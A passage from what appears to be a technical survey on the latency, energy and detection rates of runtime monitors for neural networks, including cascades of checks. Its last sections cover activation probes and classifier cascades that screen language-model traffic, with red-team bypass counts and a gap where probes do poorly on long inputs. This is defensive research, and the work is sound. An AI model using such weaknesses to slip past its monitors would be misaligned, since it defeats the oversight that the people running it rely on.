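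The 29 × 29 grey image contains 179 times fewer values than the original colour image, but the response time fell by little more than a third. So most of the remaining time was probably spent on something other than the encoder's arithmetic, such as handling images or calculating the final score. The score calculation seems to have taken longer than the encoder in the tests by Ramakrishna and colleagues, too.

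Using fewer bits did not always save time. On the Jetson's GPU, the 16-bit β-VAE detector was usually slower than the 32-bit one, probably because the program spent time converting numbers. With small images, the 8-bit version on the CPU was faster than the GPU versions. Quantizing the optical-flow detector at its original image size brought no improvement on the Jetson.

The Coral TPU accelerator did not support leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets small negative values through, so Yuhas and colleagues had to use plain ReLU. The encoder was meant to output the logarithm of each latent variable's variance, which is often negative, but plain ReLU cannot produce negative numbers. As a result, the latent variables no longer responded to separate properties of the scene. The problem disappeared when they trained the encoder to output the variance itself.

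Yuhas and colleagues also split the β-VAE detector into a chain of separate processes that passed results through ROS, a common software framework for robots. The chain took longer to respond than a single process on every device and at every precision, and its throughput was no higher. Splitting the work can in principle raise throughput, because one process can prepare the next image while another finishes the last one. The researchers suspect that the processes spent time waiting while the system moved data between memory and slower storage, which is a particular risk on a 2 GB board.

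They chose the settings for specific kinds of unusual image, most of them made by adding rain or snow to ordinary images, so the smaller detectors may do worse on other kinds. Rahiminasab and colleagues, who removed neurons instead of pixels, also found that the amount that can be removed depends on what the detector is meant to detect. After a small initial drop, the AUROC for detecting rain stayed stable until they had removed 70% of the neurons, while the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar backgrounds stayed stable only until they had removed 50%.

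### Quantizing the monitored network

Engineers often quantize the monitored network too, which changes the features and logits that many monitors use. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), conversion to 8-bit numbers lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 73.0% to 66.5%. A Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy, but its AUC as a classifier fell by about 0.08. This drop in AUC means that its scores became much less informative, which matters for monitors that compare such scores with a threshold.

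Quantization can also reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. According to *Recti-Q* (2026), storing the weights of several image classifiers in 4 bits hardly changed their accuracy on standard test images, but one vision transformer lost more than 4 percentage points on sketches. Engineers who test a quantized model only on standard images would miss this loss.

OOD detection can suffer even more. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) examines vision-language models, which relate images to text, quantized to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. For a large version of the CLIP model, the AUROC for OOD detection fell by at most 5%, averaged over several detection scores. For a smaller CLIP model trained on the same data, it fell by up to 25%, depending on the quantization method. A 25% loss would reduce an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.68.

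Thresholds, class means and activation boxes computed with the 32-bit network may not suit the quantized one. Engineers can recompute them by running the training images through the quantized network, and should then measure the detection rate again.

### Microcontrollers

On a microcontroller, memory often limits which checks are possible. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) used two boards, one with 512 KB of RAM and 2 MB of flash (permanent storage) and one with 64 KB of RAM and 256 KB of flash. Their method adds several small output blocks to the end of the network. During training, each block learns from a temporary classifier attached to an earlier layer. The device averages the blocks' predictions after a single forward pass.

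On the larger board, QUTE took 47% less time than a deep ensemble and 31% less than an early-exit ensemble, which averages the outputs of classifiers attached to several layers. On the smaller board, neither ensemble fit in memory for the CIFAR10 network. The early-exit ensemble exceeded the available memory by 270 KB, but the deep ensemble did so by only 1.9 KB, so slightly more compact code might have allowed it to fit.

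The reliability gains over the unmodified network were mostly small. The AUROC for detecting wrong predictions, including those on corrupted inputs, rose from 0.75 to 0.87 for MNIST, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 for spoken commands and from 0.84 to 0.86 for CIFAR10.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, use small added networks to predict a layer's activations from those of the layer before, and treat a large prediction error as suspicious. They estimate that this adds less than 2% to the arithmetic. Their measured times per input are harder to interpret:

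| Board and task | Unmodified network | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, speech | 60 ms | 70 ms | 85 ms | 52 ms |
| Larger, CIFAR10 | 95 ms | 125 ms | 110 ms | 83 ms |
| Smaller, speech | 170 ms | 200 ms | 240 ms | 113 ms |
| Smaller, CIFAR10 | 260 ms | did not fit | did not fit | 178 ms |

The network appears to run faster with the monitor than without it. An added check cannot speed up the network, so the difference must come from how the programs were built. According to a note to the results, the SNAP-UQ version was compiled with 8-bit numbers and merged operations, which suggests that the unmodified network was not. The table therefore gives no overhead ratio for the monitor.

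The memory and energy figures are also questionable. SNAP-UQ reportedly needs 85 KB of RAM for CIFAR10 on the smaller board, which has only 64 KB if it is the same model as in QUTE. The unmodified speech network uses 2.1 mJ in 60 ms on the larger board and 6.0 mJ in 170 ms on the smaller one. Both work out at an average power of 35 mW, although Ghanathe and Wilton give typical values of 285 mW and 25 mW for their two boards. SNAP-UQ had the highest or joint-highest AUROC for detecting wrong predictions on all three tasks, but the AUROCs for the other methods are identical to those in QUTE, so Lamaakal and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods.

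### Monitors built into hardware

An FPGA can run a check in a dedicated circuit, so the check doesn't have to wait for software. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built such a monitor for a small CIFAR10 network. It records eight numbers per image, including the average brightness, the largest activation in one layer and the highest softmax value. It stores each number's usual range for each class and flags an image if any number is outside the range for the predicted class.

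The circuit compares all eight numbers with all the ranges at once and decides within two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds. That time excludes computing the eight numbers, which the board's ordinary processor does in software. Even a circuit that read one value per clock cycle would need 22 microseconds to read the 3,072 values of a CIFAR10 image, about 1,500 times as long as the decision. The comparison circuit takes up about 7% of the chip's logic and uses an estimated 151 mW.

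The monitor was useful against altered weights, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Sateesan and Dushku flipped up to 500 random bits in the network's 32-bit weights. The monitor raised hardly more alarms for altered networks that kept their accuracy than for the intact one, but it raised an alarm on 66.5% to 100% of images for those that lost accuracy. Random flips in 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights did almost no harm, leaving the monitor little to detect. Integers have no exponent bits, so one flip cannot turn a small weight into an enormous one.

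The same monitor flagged only 13.6% of house-number images, which are OOD for this network, and 15.3% of images with the heaviest fog. A Mahalanobis detector using the same eight numbers flagged 4.9% of the house-number images, and adding 224 more activation averages raised this only to 5.4%. Detection is limited because the numbers the monitor reads contain too little information about such images. The simplified circuit does not limit detection, since it gives exactly the same results as checking the ranges in software.

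Because altered weights stay in memory, Sateesan and Dushku raise the final alarm only if at least two of the last three images are flagged. If flags on an intact network are independent, this rule still gives a false alarm every two or three minutes at 30 images per second. Requiring four flags among the last six images would reduce this to about one every 85 hours, but would also lower the chance of detecting the least obvious harmful case within twelve images from at least 99% to about 94%.

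### How to time a monitor

A sound timing of the system with and without the monitor includes these steps:

1. **Warm up.** The first passes are slower because the software is still setting up memory and the GPU. In an early run by Swami and Chougule, the first pass took 3.21 ms and later ones about 1.22 ms. They then ran ten passes before starting to measure.
2. **Wait for the GPU.** A program hands work to the GPU and continues at once, so it must wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock. Otherwise, the forward pass may seem to take almost no time, and the next step that needs its result is charged for the wait. A 10 ms forward pass and a 0.5 ms check might then appear as 0.1 ms and 10.4 ms.
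3. **Process one input at a time,** if the system will receive them that way.
4. **Include data transfer.** In *Optimizing Transformer Neural Network for Real-Time Outlier Detection on FPGAs* (2026), a GPU was slower than a CPU for single samples, because moving the data took longer than running the small detector on the CPU. The FPGA was about ten times as fast as the CPU, and its time did not vary.
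5. **Report high percentiles as well as the average.** At 30 images per second, one image in 100 means one about every three seconds.
6. **Record peak memory,** including the monitor's stored data.

Estimating high percentiles of inference time requires many measurements. In *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), three image networks each processed 24 images on a Jetson AGX Orin, so the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest images. With 1,000 images, ten are slower than the 99th percentile. Engineers should also measure the percentile for the network and monitor together, because the two may be slow on different images, and adding their separate 99th percentiles can then give the wrong total.

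Reliability should also be tested on the device, since processors can round differently. In the same Jetson measurements, the GPU exactly reproduced one network's stored results for 21 of 24 images, and the differences for the other three were tiny.

### Energy

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a monitor that adds 2 ms at 10 W uses 20 mJ per image. The result depends on which parts of the device the power reading covers. *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) gives readings for a whole Jetson Orin Nano board, including its CPU and memory, and for the GPU alone in a data centre, and states that the two are not directly equivalent.

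The power sensor may also be too slow for a short check. The Jetson readings in that paper were about 20 ms apart, so a 1 ms check could fall between two of them. Engineers can instead run the system for several minutes with and without the monitor, then divide the difference in energy by the number of images. For their microcontrollers, Lamaakal and colleagues measured the board's supply current 20,000 times per second, or 20 times per millisecond. *TCUQ* (2025), which describes another microcontroller monitor, also reports energy figures based on measured supply current.

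### Load from other tasks

A monitor in a robot or car shares the device with other programs. Yuhas and colleagues found that the Jetson Nano could comfortably run their original optical-flow detector at 20 images per second, but only if nothing else was using the board. Swami and Chougule measured how MobileNetV2 slowed down when another program kept the memory or storage busy:

| Processor and load | Average | 99th percentile | Slowest |
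|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, no load | 1.23 ms | 1.28 ms | 3.92 ms |
| GPU, memory load | 1.47 ms | 1.61 ms | 6.79 ms |
| GPU, storage load | 1.49 ms | 2.32 ms | 2.88 ms |
| CPU, no load | 171 ms | 220 ms | 250 ms |
| CPU, memory load | 178 ms | 209 ms | 265 ms |

The percentiles are averages over several runs of 100 images each. On the GPU, storage load raised the average by 21% and the 99th percentile by 82%. On the CPU, memory load seems to have made little difference to the averages, but in one of the five runs nearly every image took about 198 ms, while times in the other four varied widely. Engineers would have to look at the runs separately to notice this.

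Swami and Chougule also checked the software's clock against an external logic analyser. Their program switched an electrical pin on before each forward pass and off afterwards, and the analyser recorded the pulses. In 35 runs, the two sets of times agreed. In each of the three runs with storage load, the software recorded all 100 forward passes, but the analyser recorded about 60 pulses in one run and no usable pulses in the other two.

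This means that nobody could confirm the software's times under storage load, and the software's own log showed no sign of a problem. The times may still have been right, because the fault may have been in the pin signal or in the computer that recorded it. The outside measurement can also introduce errors. Swami and Chougule first marked the start of each recording with a 200 ms pulse, but their analysis mistook slow CPU passes for this marker and matched times to the wrong images without reporting an error. A 1,000 ms marker solved the problem. Without a logic analyser, engineers can at least compare two software clocks or test whether the recorded intervals add up to the total elapsed time.

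## Running several checks in sequence

No single check catches every kind of error, so engineers often combine several. In one design, the monitor rejects a prediction if any check raises an alarm. This catches more errors but causes more false alarms. In another, a quick check handles every input and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower check. This saves time and removes false alarms, but errors that the quick check misses never reach the slower one.

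### Rejecting on any alarm

Suppose one check detects 80% of errors, another detects 60%, and each rejects 5% of correct predictions. If the checks are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so together they detect 92%. Both accept a correct prediction with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%.

Real checks are often not independent, as Karne's test of safety filters showed. If the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between the two misses is ρ, then

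probability that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.196 = 0.139, and the detection rate falls to 86%. The same calculation works for false alarms, and the possible results cover a wide range:

| Overlap between the alarms | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 100% | 10% |
| Independent checks | 92% | 9.75% |
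| Correlation of 0.3 | 86% | 8.3% |
| As large as possible | 80% | 5% |

The two checks may flag many of the same errors but few of the same correct predictions. In the worst case, the weaker check catches no errors that the stronger one misses, and all its false alarms are on different images. Adding it then leaves the detection rate at 80% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%.

An extra check may not be worthwhile even if it improves detection, because engineers could get the same improvement by lowering the stronger check's threshold. If the stronger check alone detects 92% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 9.75%, the other check only adds inference time.

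The monitor can stop at the first alarm, but this usually saves little time. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the check raised 875 alarms, so a second check would still have to run on the other 91% of the inputs.

### Passing only suspicious inputs to a slower check

Suppose a network gets 5% of its inputs wrong. A quick check adds 0.01 forward passes, detects 95% of errors and flags 20% of correct predictions. A slow check adds 3 forward passes, detects 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct predictions. The slow check runs only on inputs that the quick check has flagged, and the monitor rejects a prediction only if both flag it. If the checks are independent, 10,000 inputs give these numbers:

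| | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the quick check | 475 | 1,900 | 2,375 |
| Flagged by both | about 428 | 95 | about 523 |

The quick check takes as long as 100 forward passes in total, and the slow check as long as 2,375 × 3 = 7,125. The mean added time is therefore about 0.72 forward passes per input. The detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

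The slow check spends 80% of its time on correct predictions, so a more accurate network hardly reduces the mean added time. Even if the network erred on only 1% of inputs, the mean would still be 0.63 forward passes. Raising the quick check's threshold saves more time. If the quick check then flags 90% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, the mean falls to 0.43 forward passes, but the detection rate falls to 81%.

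Overlap between the alarms now raises both rates instead of lowering them. Depending on the overlap, the detection rate can range from 85% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 5%. The detection rate varies fairly little, but the false-alarm rate could be five times the calculated value if the same odd-looking images set off both checks. Engineers should measure the slow check's rates on inputs that the quick check has flagged, instead of relying on its rates for all inputs.

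A variant uses two thresholds for the quick check. The monitor accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, rejects those that score above the upper one, and runs the slow check only on those in between. Suppose 95% of errors and 20% of correct predictions score above the lower threshold, and 60% of errors and 1% of correct predictions score above the upper one. The slow check then runs on 35% of errors and 19% of correct predictions.

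| Monitor | Mean added passes | Most added passes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95% | 20% |
| Slow check only | 3 | 3 | 90% | 5% |
| Cascade, one threshold | 0.72 | 3.01 | 85.5% | 1% |
| Cascade, two thresholds | 0.60 | 3.01 | 91.5% | 1.95% |

Neither cascade shortens the worst case. If a forward pass takes 10 ms, the cascade with one threshold has a mean total time of 17.2 ms, but an input that needs both checks takes 40.1 ms. Running both checks at once would shorten this wait but lose the savings. The mean can also rise with changing conditions. For example, if a car enters fog and the quick check flags 90% of the images, the mean added time rises from 0.72 to 2.71 forward passes, at a time when the car may need its results most urgently.

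### Which check to run first

When any alarm leads to rejection, let checks A and B take times *a* and *b* and raise alarms on shares *p* and *q* of all inputs. Running A first takes *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and running B first takes *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. A should therefore go first if

*a*/*p* < *b*/*q*

Running the slower check first can take less time on average if it flags many more inputs. If check A takes 0.2 forward passes and flags 2% of inputs, while check B takes 0.5 and flags 25%, their ratios of time to fraction flagged are 10 and 2. When the second check runs only on inputs the first did not flag, running B first takes 0.65 forward passes on average, compared with 0.69 for running A first.

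When the monitor rejects only if both checks raise an alarm, it can stop as soon as one check accepts the input. The best order then depends on each check's time divided by the share of inputs it accepts, 1 − *p* or 1 − *q*. In the example with 5% errors, this ratio is 0.01/0.7625 = 0.013 for the quick check and 3/0.9075 = 3.3 for the slow one. Running the slow check first would raise the mean time from 0.72 to just over 3 forward passes, with the same final decisions.

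In both designs, the check that takes the least time per input settled goes first. For two checks, this rule holds even if their results are correlated. With three or more, it is exact only if the checks are independent. Otherwise, engineers have to measure how many of the inputs left by earlier checks each one settles. A check that reads late activations also has to wait for the forward pass, however little time it takes per input settled.

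The best order can change during use. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (Daghero, Moghaddam and Kjærgaard, 2026) describes a cascade that speeds up classification. It does not detect errors, but the same arithmetic applies to ordering checks. Small yes/no classifiers each test for one class. A confident yes ends the computation, a confident no leads to the next small classifier, and an uncertain result leads straight to the full network. Because the small classifiers all take about the same time, the one that most often gives a confident yes should go first. A controller therefore sorts them by how often each class has recently occurred.

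On a Raspberry Pi 4B, the full network took 14.24 ms per soil photograph. After a large change in class frequencies, a cascade with a fixed order took 9.81 ms and an adaptive cascade took 5.96 ms. Some inputs will go through every stage, so the controller also turns off small classifiers until the total time of the remaining stages is below the deadline.

Operation counts again predicted running time poorly. For CIFAR10, the cascade needed up to 46% fewer multiply-adds than the full network, but the fixed-order version, in what appears to be the same configuration, was only 10% faster.

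### ODD, OOD and OMS checks on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three checks in series on their runway detector. This is a small network, YOLOv5-n, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The checks run in this order:

1. The ODD check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a fixed landing cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
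2. The OOD check measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. After the forward pass, the OMS check compares the logits of each detected runway with boxes recorded from correct detections in training.

The ordinary test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images taken from outside the landing cone. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. For a detection to count as correct, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of the images.

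The last three columns of this table are calculated from the reported values:

| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
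| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement one another, because their combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. For all three checks, the combined gain is 0.097 and the sum is 0.127. If the checks were independent, they would together detect 51% of errors. They actually detect 48%, so their detections overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

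This is weaker evidence of complementarity than it seems, because checks that reject images at random are also independent. Two random checks that each reject 20% of images would together catch 36% of errors, about the same share as the ODD and OOD checks catch together. On these images, the ODD and OOD checks hardly distinguish errors from correct predictions. All three checks together reject 41% of images, but the error rate among the accepted ones falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS check alone lowers it to 18.1% while rejecting 11%.

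These figures somewhat understate how well the ODD check works, because it is meant to reject images from outside the landing cone even when the network's output is correct. The OOD check was also deliberately simple.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the 2,212 images, each at three levels of severity. This gave 15 altered test sets. They left out the ODD check, since the corruptions do not change the aircraft's position. Each cell in the last three columns gives the values for the OOD check alone / the OMS check alone / both together:

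| Corruption and severity | Error rate | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 0.281 | 0.238 / 0.066 / 0.248 | 0.043 / 0.215 / 0.033 | 0.572 / 0.085 / 0.589 |
| Brightness, medium | 0.451 | 0.446 / 0.128 / 0.447 | 0.005 / 0.323 / 0.005 | 0.537 / 0.090 / 0.539 |
| Brightness, large | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.204 / 0.605 | 0.000 / 0.401 / 0.000 | 0.395 / 0.098 / 0.395 |
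| Defocus blur, small | 0.246 | 0.073 / 0.055 / 0.105 | 0.173 / 0.192 / 0.141 | 0.267 / 0.082 / 0.317 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 / 0.094 / 0.421 | 0.000 / 0.327 / 0.000 | 0.579 / 0.116 / 0.579 |
| Defocus blur, large | 0.616 | 0.616 / 0.130 / 0.616 | 0.000 / 0.486 / 0.000 | 0.384 / 0.154 / 0.384 |
| Fog, small | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.050 / 0.115 | 0.153 / 0.192 / 0.126 | 0.311 / 0.076 / 0.351 |
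| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 / 0.057 / 0.211 | 0.062 / 0.204 / 0.050 | 0.587 / 0.086 / 0.602 |
| Fog, large | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.080 / 0.284 | 0.012 / 0.213 / 0.009 | 0.666 / 0.090 / 0.672 |
| Frosted blur, small | 0.272 | 0.052 / 0.049 / 0.089 | 0.220 / 0.223 / 0.184 | 0.144 / 0.092 / 0.218 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.062 / 0.112 | 0.327 / 0.326 / 0.275 | 0.134 / 0.108 / 0.214 |
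| Frosted blur, large | 0.407 | 0.284 / 0.083 / 0.306 | 0.124 / 0.324 / 0.101 | 0.433 / 0.104 / 0.460 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.039 / 0.319 | 0.000 / 0.280 / 0.000 | 0.679 / 0.114 / 0.679 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.600 | 0.600 / 0.037 / 0.600 | 0.000 / 0.563 / 0.000 | 0.400 / 0.146 / 0.400 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.047 / 0.816 | 0.000 / 0.769 / 0.000 | 0.184 / 0.085 / 0.184 |

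The OOD check catches every error in six of the 15 sets, but only by rejecting all or nearly all of the images. In the heaviest fog, the network is still right on 71% of images, and the check rejects 94% of these. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. With medium frosted blur, by contrast, the error rate is nearly double that on ordinary images, but the check catches only 16% of the errors.

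With the strongest noise, the OMS check catches 6% of errors and rejects 46% of correct predictions, which is much worse than chance. This may be because the network often detects no runway in these images, so the check has no logits to compare. Dario and colleagues suggest that corruption can disturb an OMS check along with the network it depends on. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first, which is a reason besides speed to run the checks in this order.

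They did not measure time. The order could still save computation, because an image rejected by the ODD or OOD check needs no forward pass if the system has no use for its prediction. These two checks reject 35% of the images in the ordinary test set, so skipping those forward passes reduces the total time as long as the two checks together take less than about 35% of the time of a forward pass per image.

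### Checks that can end the computation early

A check in the middle of the network can save the rest of the forward pass. Aketi, Panda and Roy (2020), in *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors*, attached small classifiers to two intermediate layers, which they call validation layers. At each of these layers, there is one yes/no classifier per class, which reads only the feature maps most relevant to that class. The class with the highest score is the layer's prediction. The monitor then works as follows:

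1. If the two layers predict different classes, it stops the computation and rejects the input.
2. If they agree and both scores are above a threshold, it stops and accepts their prediction.
3. If they agree but either score is too low, it runs the rest of the network and accepts the prediction only if the final layer agrees too.

Aketi and colleagues compared this method with the maximum softmax probability, setting the softmax threshold so that both methods had the same false-alarm rate:

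| Network and images | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, added classifiers | Errors caught, maximum softmax | Computation saved by added classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR10 | 6.1% | 44% | 57% | 33% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 5.8% | 44% | 66% | 18% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR100 | 7.7% | 46% | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR100 | 11.2% | 51% | 63% | 6% |

A monitor of this kind can have a negative overhead ratio, about −0.33 in the first row if time falls in proportion to computation. But in every row it detects fewer errors than the softmax score, which adds almost no computation.

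The savings depend on where the validation layers are. With VGG-16 on CIFAR10, they were the 7th and 8th layers, so stopping there skipped half of the network. With ResNet-34, they were the 31st and 32nd, so few layers were left to skip, even though computation ended there for 88% of images. Moving the validation layers earlier catches more errors but also rejects more correct predictions, because early layers do not yet separate the classes well. Layers just before the output tend to give the same prediction as the output, even when it is wrong.

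*MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) uses early exits to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Its network has five exits, each with its own classifier. Before the forward pass, the detector compresses the image without loss, for example as a PNG file, and divides the file size by the largest size among the in-distribution images. This ratio determines the exit. Simple images compress well and leave early, while an image whose file is half the maximum size leaves at the third exit. The detector then takes the image's energy score at that exit and subtracts the exit's average score for in-distribution images, so that one threshold works for all five exits.

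They trained the network on CIFAR100 and tested it on ten sets of unfamiliar images:

| Exit | Share of full computation | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 25% | 0.777 | 71% | 65.4% |
| Always the second | 49% | 0.831 | 57% | 71.2% |
| Always the third | 66% | 0.847 | 58% | 74.3% |
| Always the fourth | 84% | 0.853 | 57% | 75.1% |
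| Always the last | 100% | 0.845 | 59% | 75.4% |
| Chosen by file size | 76% | 0.851 | 57% | 75.3% |

The threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Choosing the exit by file size saved about a quarter of the computation without making detection worse. For the simplest set of unfamiliar images, the saving reached 71%. But most of the benefit comes from not using the last exit. Always stopping at the third exit saves more computation with nearly the same AUROC, although classification accuracy falls by about one percentage point.

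Lin and colleagues also tried stopping at the first exit that raised an alarm. This method wrongly accepted 66% of unfamiliar images, compared with 61% when they chose the exit at random. They suggest that thresholds set only on familiar images are a poor guide to which exit best detects unfamiliar ones.

Both studies used small images and counted operations instead of measuring time. When images in a batch leave at different exits, part of the processor can be idle, so the time saved may be smaller than the reduction in operations.

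More recent work applies the idea within a single check. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a small classifier that first computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations, then adds terms that combine several activations only if the result so far is uncertain. According to the paper, this often performs as well as computing every term and uses only slightly more parameters on average than a plain weighted sum.

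A network can also choose its exit based on the time left instead of the input. *UniExit* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues to the next exit only if the elapsed time, the predicted time to reach that exit and a safety margin fit within the time budget. For example, if 20 ms have elapsed, the next exit is predicted to take 9 ms and the margin is 2 ms, the total is 31 ms, so the network continues under a 33 ms budget. The method predicts the time to the next exit from the hardware's current state, because fixed timing tables become wrong when the device changes its clock speed. It does not detect errors. If engineers add a monitor to such a network, they need to calibrate it for every exit, since a busy device may return an early and less accurate prediction even for a difficult input.

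### Activation probes followed by larger classifiers

For language models, the quick check is often an activation probe, and the slow check is another language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination on conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. The probe read the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and needed about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language-model classifier. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%.

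In the cascade, the larger classifier processes only the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the monitor averages the two scores. This usually gave the same AUROC as running the larger classifier on everything, with a half to a third of the computation. For example, combining the probe with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier run on 40% of the conversations worked as well as running that classifier alone on all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter classifier that was worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two make different errors. The cascade did not improve on the best classifier's peak AUROC.

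McKenzie and colleagues choose the uncertain cases in a way that suits their test data, half of which were high-stakes. If only one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, a conversation with a median score is almost certainly harmless. Engineers would have to place the thresholds near the top of the score range instead.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, as in the variant described above. Its probe uses the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. When the probe passed 8% of requests to a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the classifier alone. The error rate is a weighted combination of misses and false alarms, and its error bars are wide,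 so the ranking is uncertain.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade did better than the Flash classifier alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. If every request cost the same to classify, passing 8% of requests to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as passing all of them, so the two figures probably describe different settings. They also found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, though new probe designs reduced the problem. This matters a great deal in a cascade, because a harmful request that the probe scores low never reaches the larger classifier.

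*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first builds a cascade from two language-model classifiers. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute as the larger and passes on about 10% of conversations. For every 100 conversations, the smaller classifier therefore uses as much compute as about 33 runs of the larger one, which runs about 10 times. This is consistent with the paper's report that the smaller classifier accounts for about 77% of the total compute.

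The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the previous single classifier. Switching to a newer, more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of three, and running the checks in sequence for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Testers who tried to get past the monitors found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts with the cascade and two in 226,000 with the single classifier. The rates are almost equal, although seven failures are too few for a precise comparison.

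Replacing the first stage with a probe saved much more, because that stage had used 77% of the cascade's compute. The new system also combines the probe's score with that of the larger classifier in the second stage. It uses an eighth as much compute as the cascade without probes and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Removing the first stage alone would still leave about a quarter of the cascade's compute, so the second stage must have come to use less too, perhaps because the probe passes on fewer conversations. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation. Flagged traffic includes both real detections and false alarms, so if nearly all conversations are harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above 0.05%.

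## Running checks in parallel, and missed deadlines

A check that runs alongside the network may add no waiting time. This works best when the check needs only the input and has a processor to itself. On a shared processor, the check can slow the network so much that its predictions arrive too late to use. A late prediction can be as harmful as a wrong one, so engineers have to count both.

### When each check can start

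| Check | Earliest start |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | At any time |
| ODD rules, image statistics, autoencoders | When the input arrives |
| Ensembles, dropout passes, altered copies | When the input arrives, but the comparison needs all the outputs |
| Activation boxes and range limits | When the monitored layer is finished |
| Softmax and energy scores | When the logits are ready |
| ODIN, judges of a driving plan | When the network has finished |

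A monitor with a separate record for each class also needs the predicted class. It can start before the prediction is ready if it compares the activations with the records of all classes and later keeps only the result for the predicted class, but this takes more computation.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) tests how much time is saved by starting the check before inference finishes. Its monitor detects adversarial attacks by finding the most important neurons in each layer and comparing them with those for training images of the predicted class. The backward version traces which neurons contributed to the predicted class, so it has to wait for the whole forward pass. The forward version picks the largest activations in each layer while the device computes the next layer.

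They simulated an accelerator with extra circuits for the check. These are the total times and energy relative to the network alone:

| Version | Time, AlexNet | Energy, AlexNet | Time, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, sorting the contributions | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 |

Replacing the sorting with a threshold saved far more time than overlapping the check with the network. Even with perfect overlap, the total time can't be shorter than the check itself. With ResNet-18, the backward check with a threshold took 2.2 times as long as the forward pass, so the total would still be about 2.2 times as long, close to the 2.1 in the table. The forward version does much the same work at a different time, so it did not save energy. On AlexNet, its AUROC was also 0.03 to 0.05 lower than those of the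 backward versions.

### One processor or two

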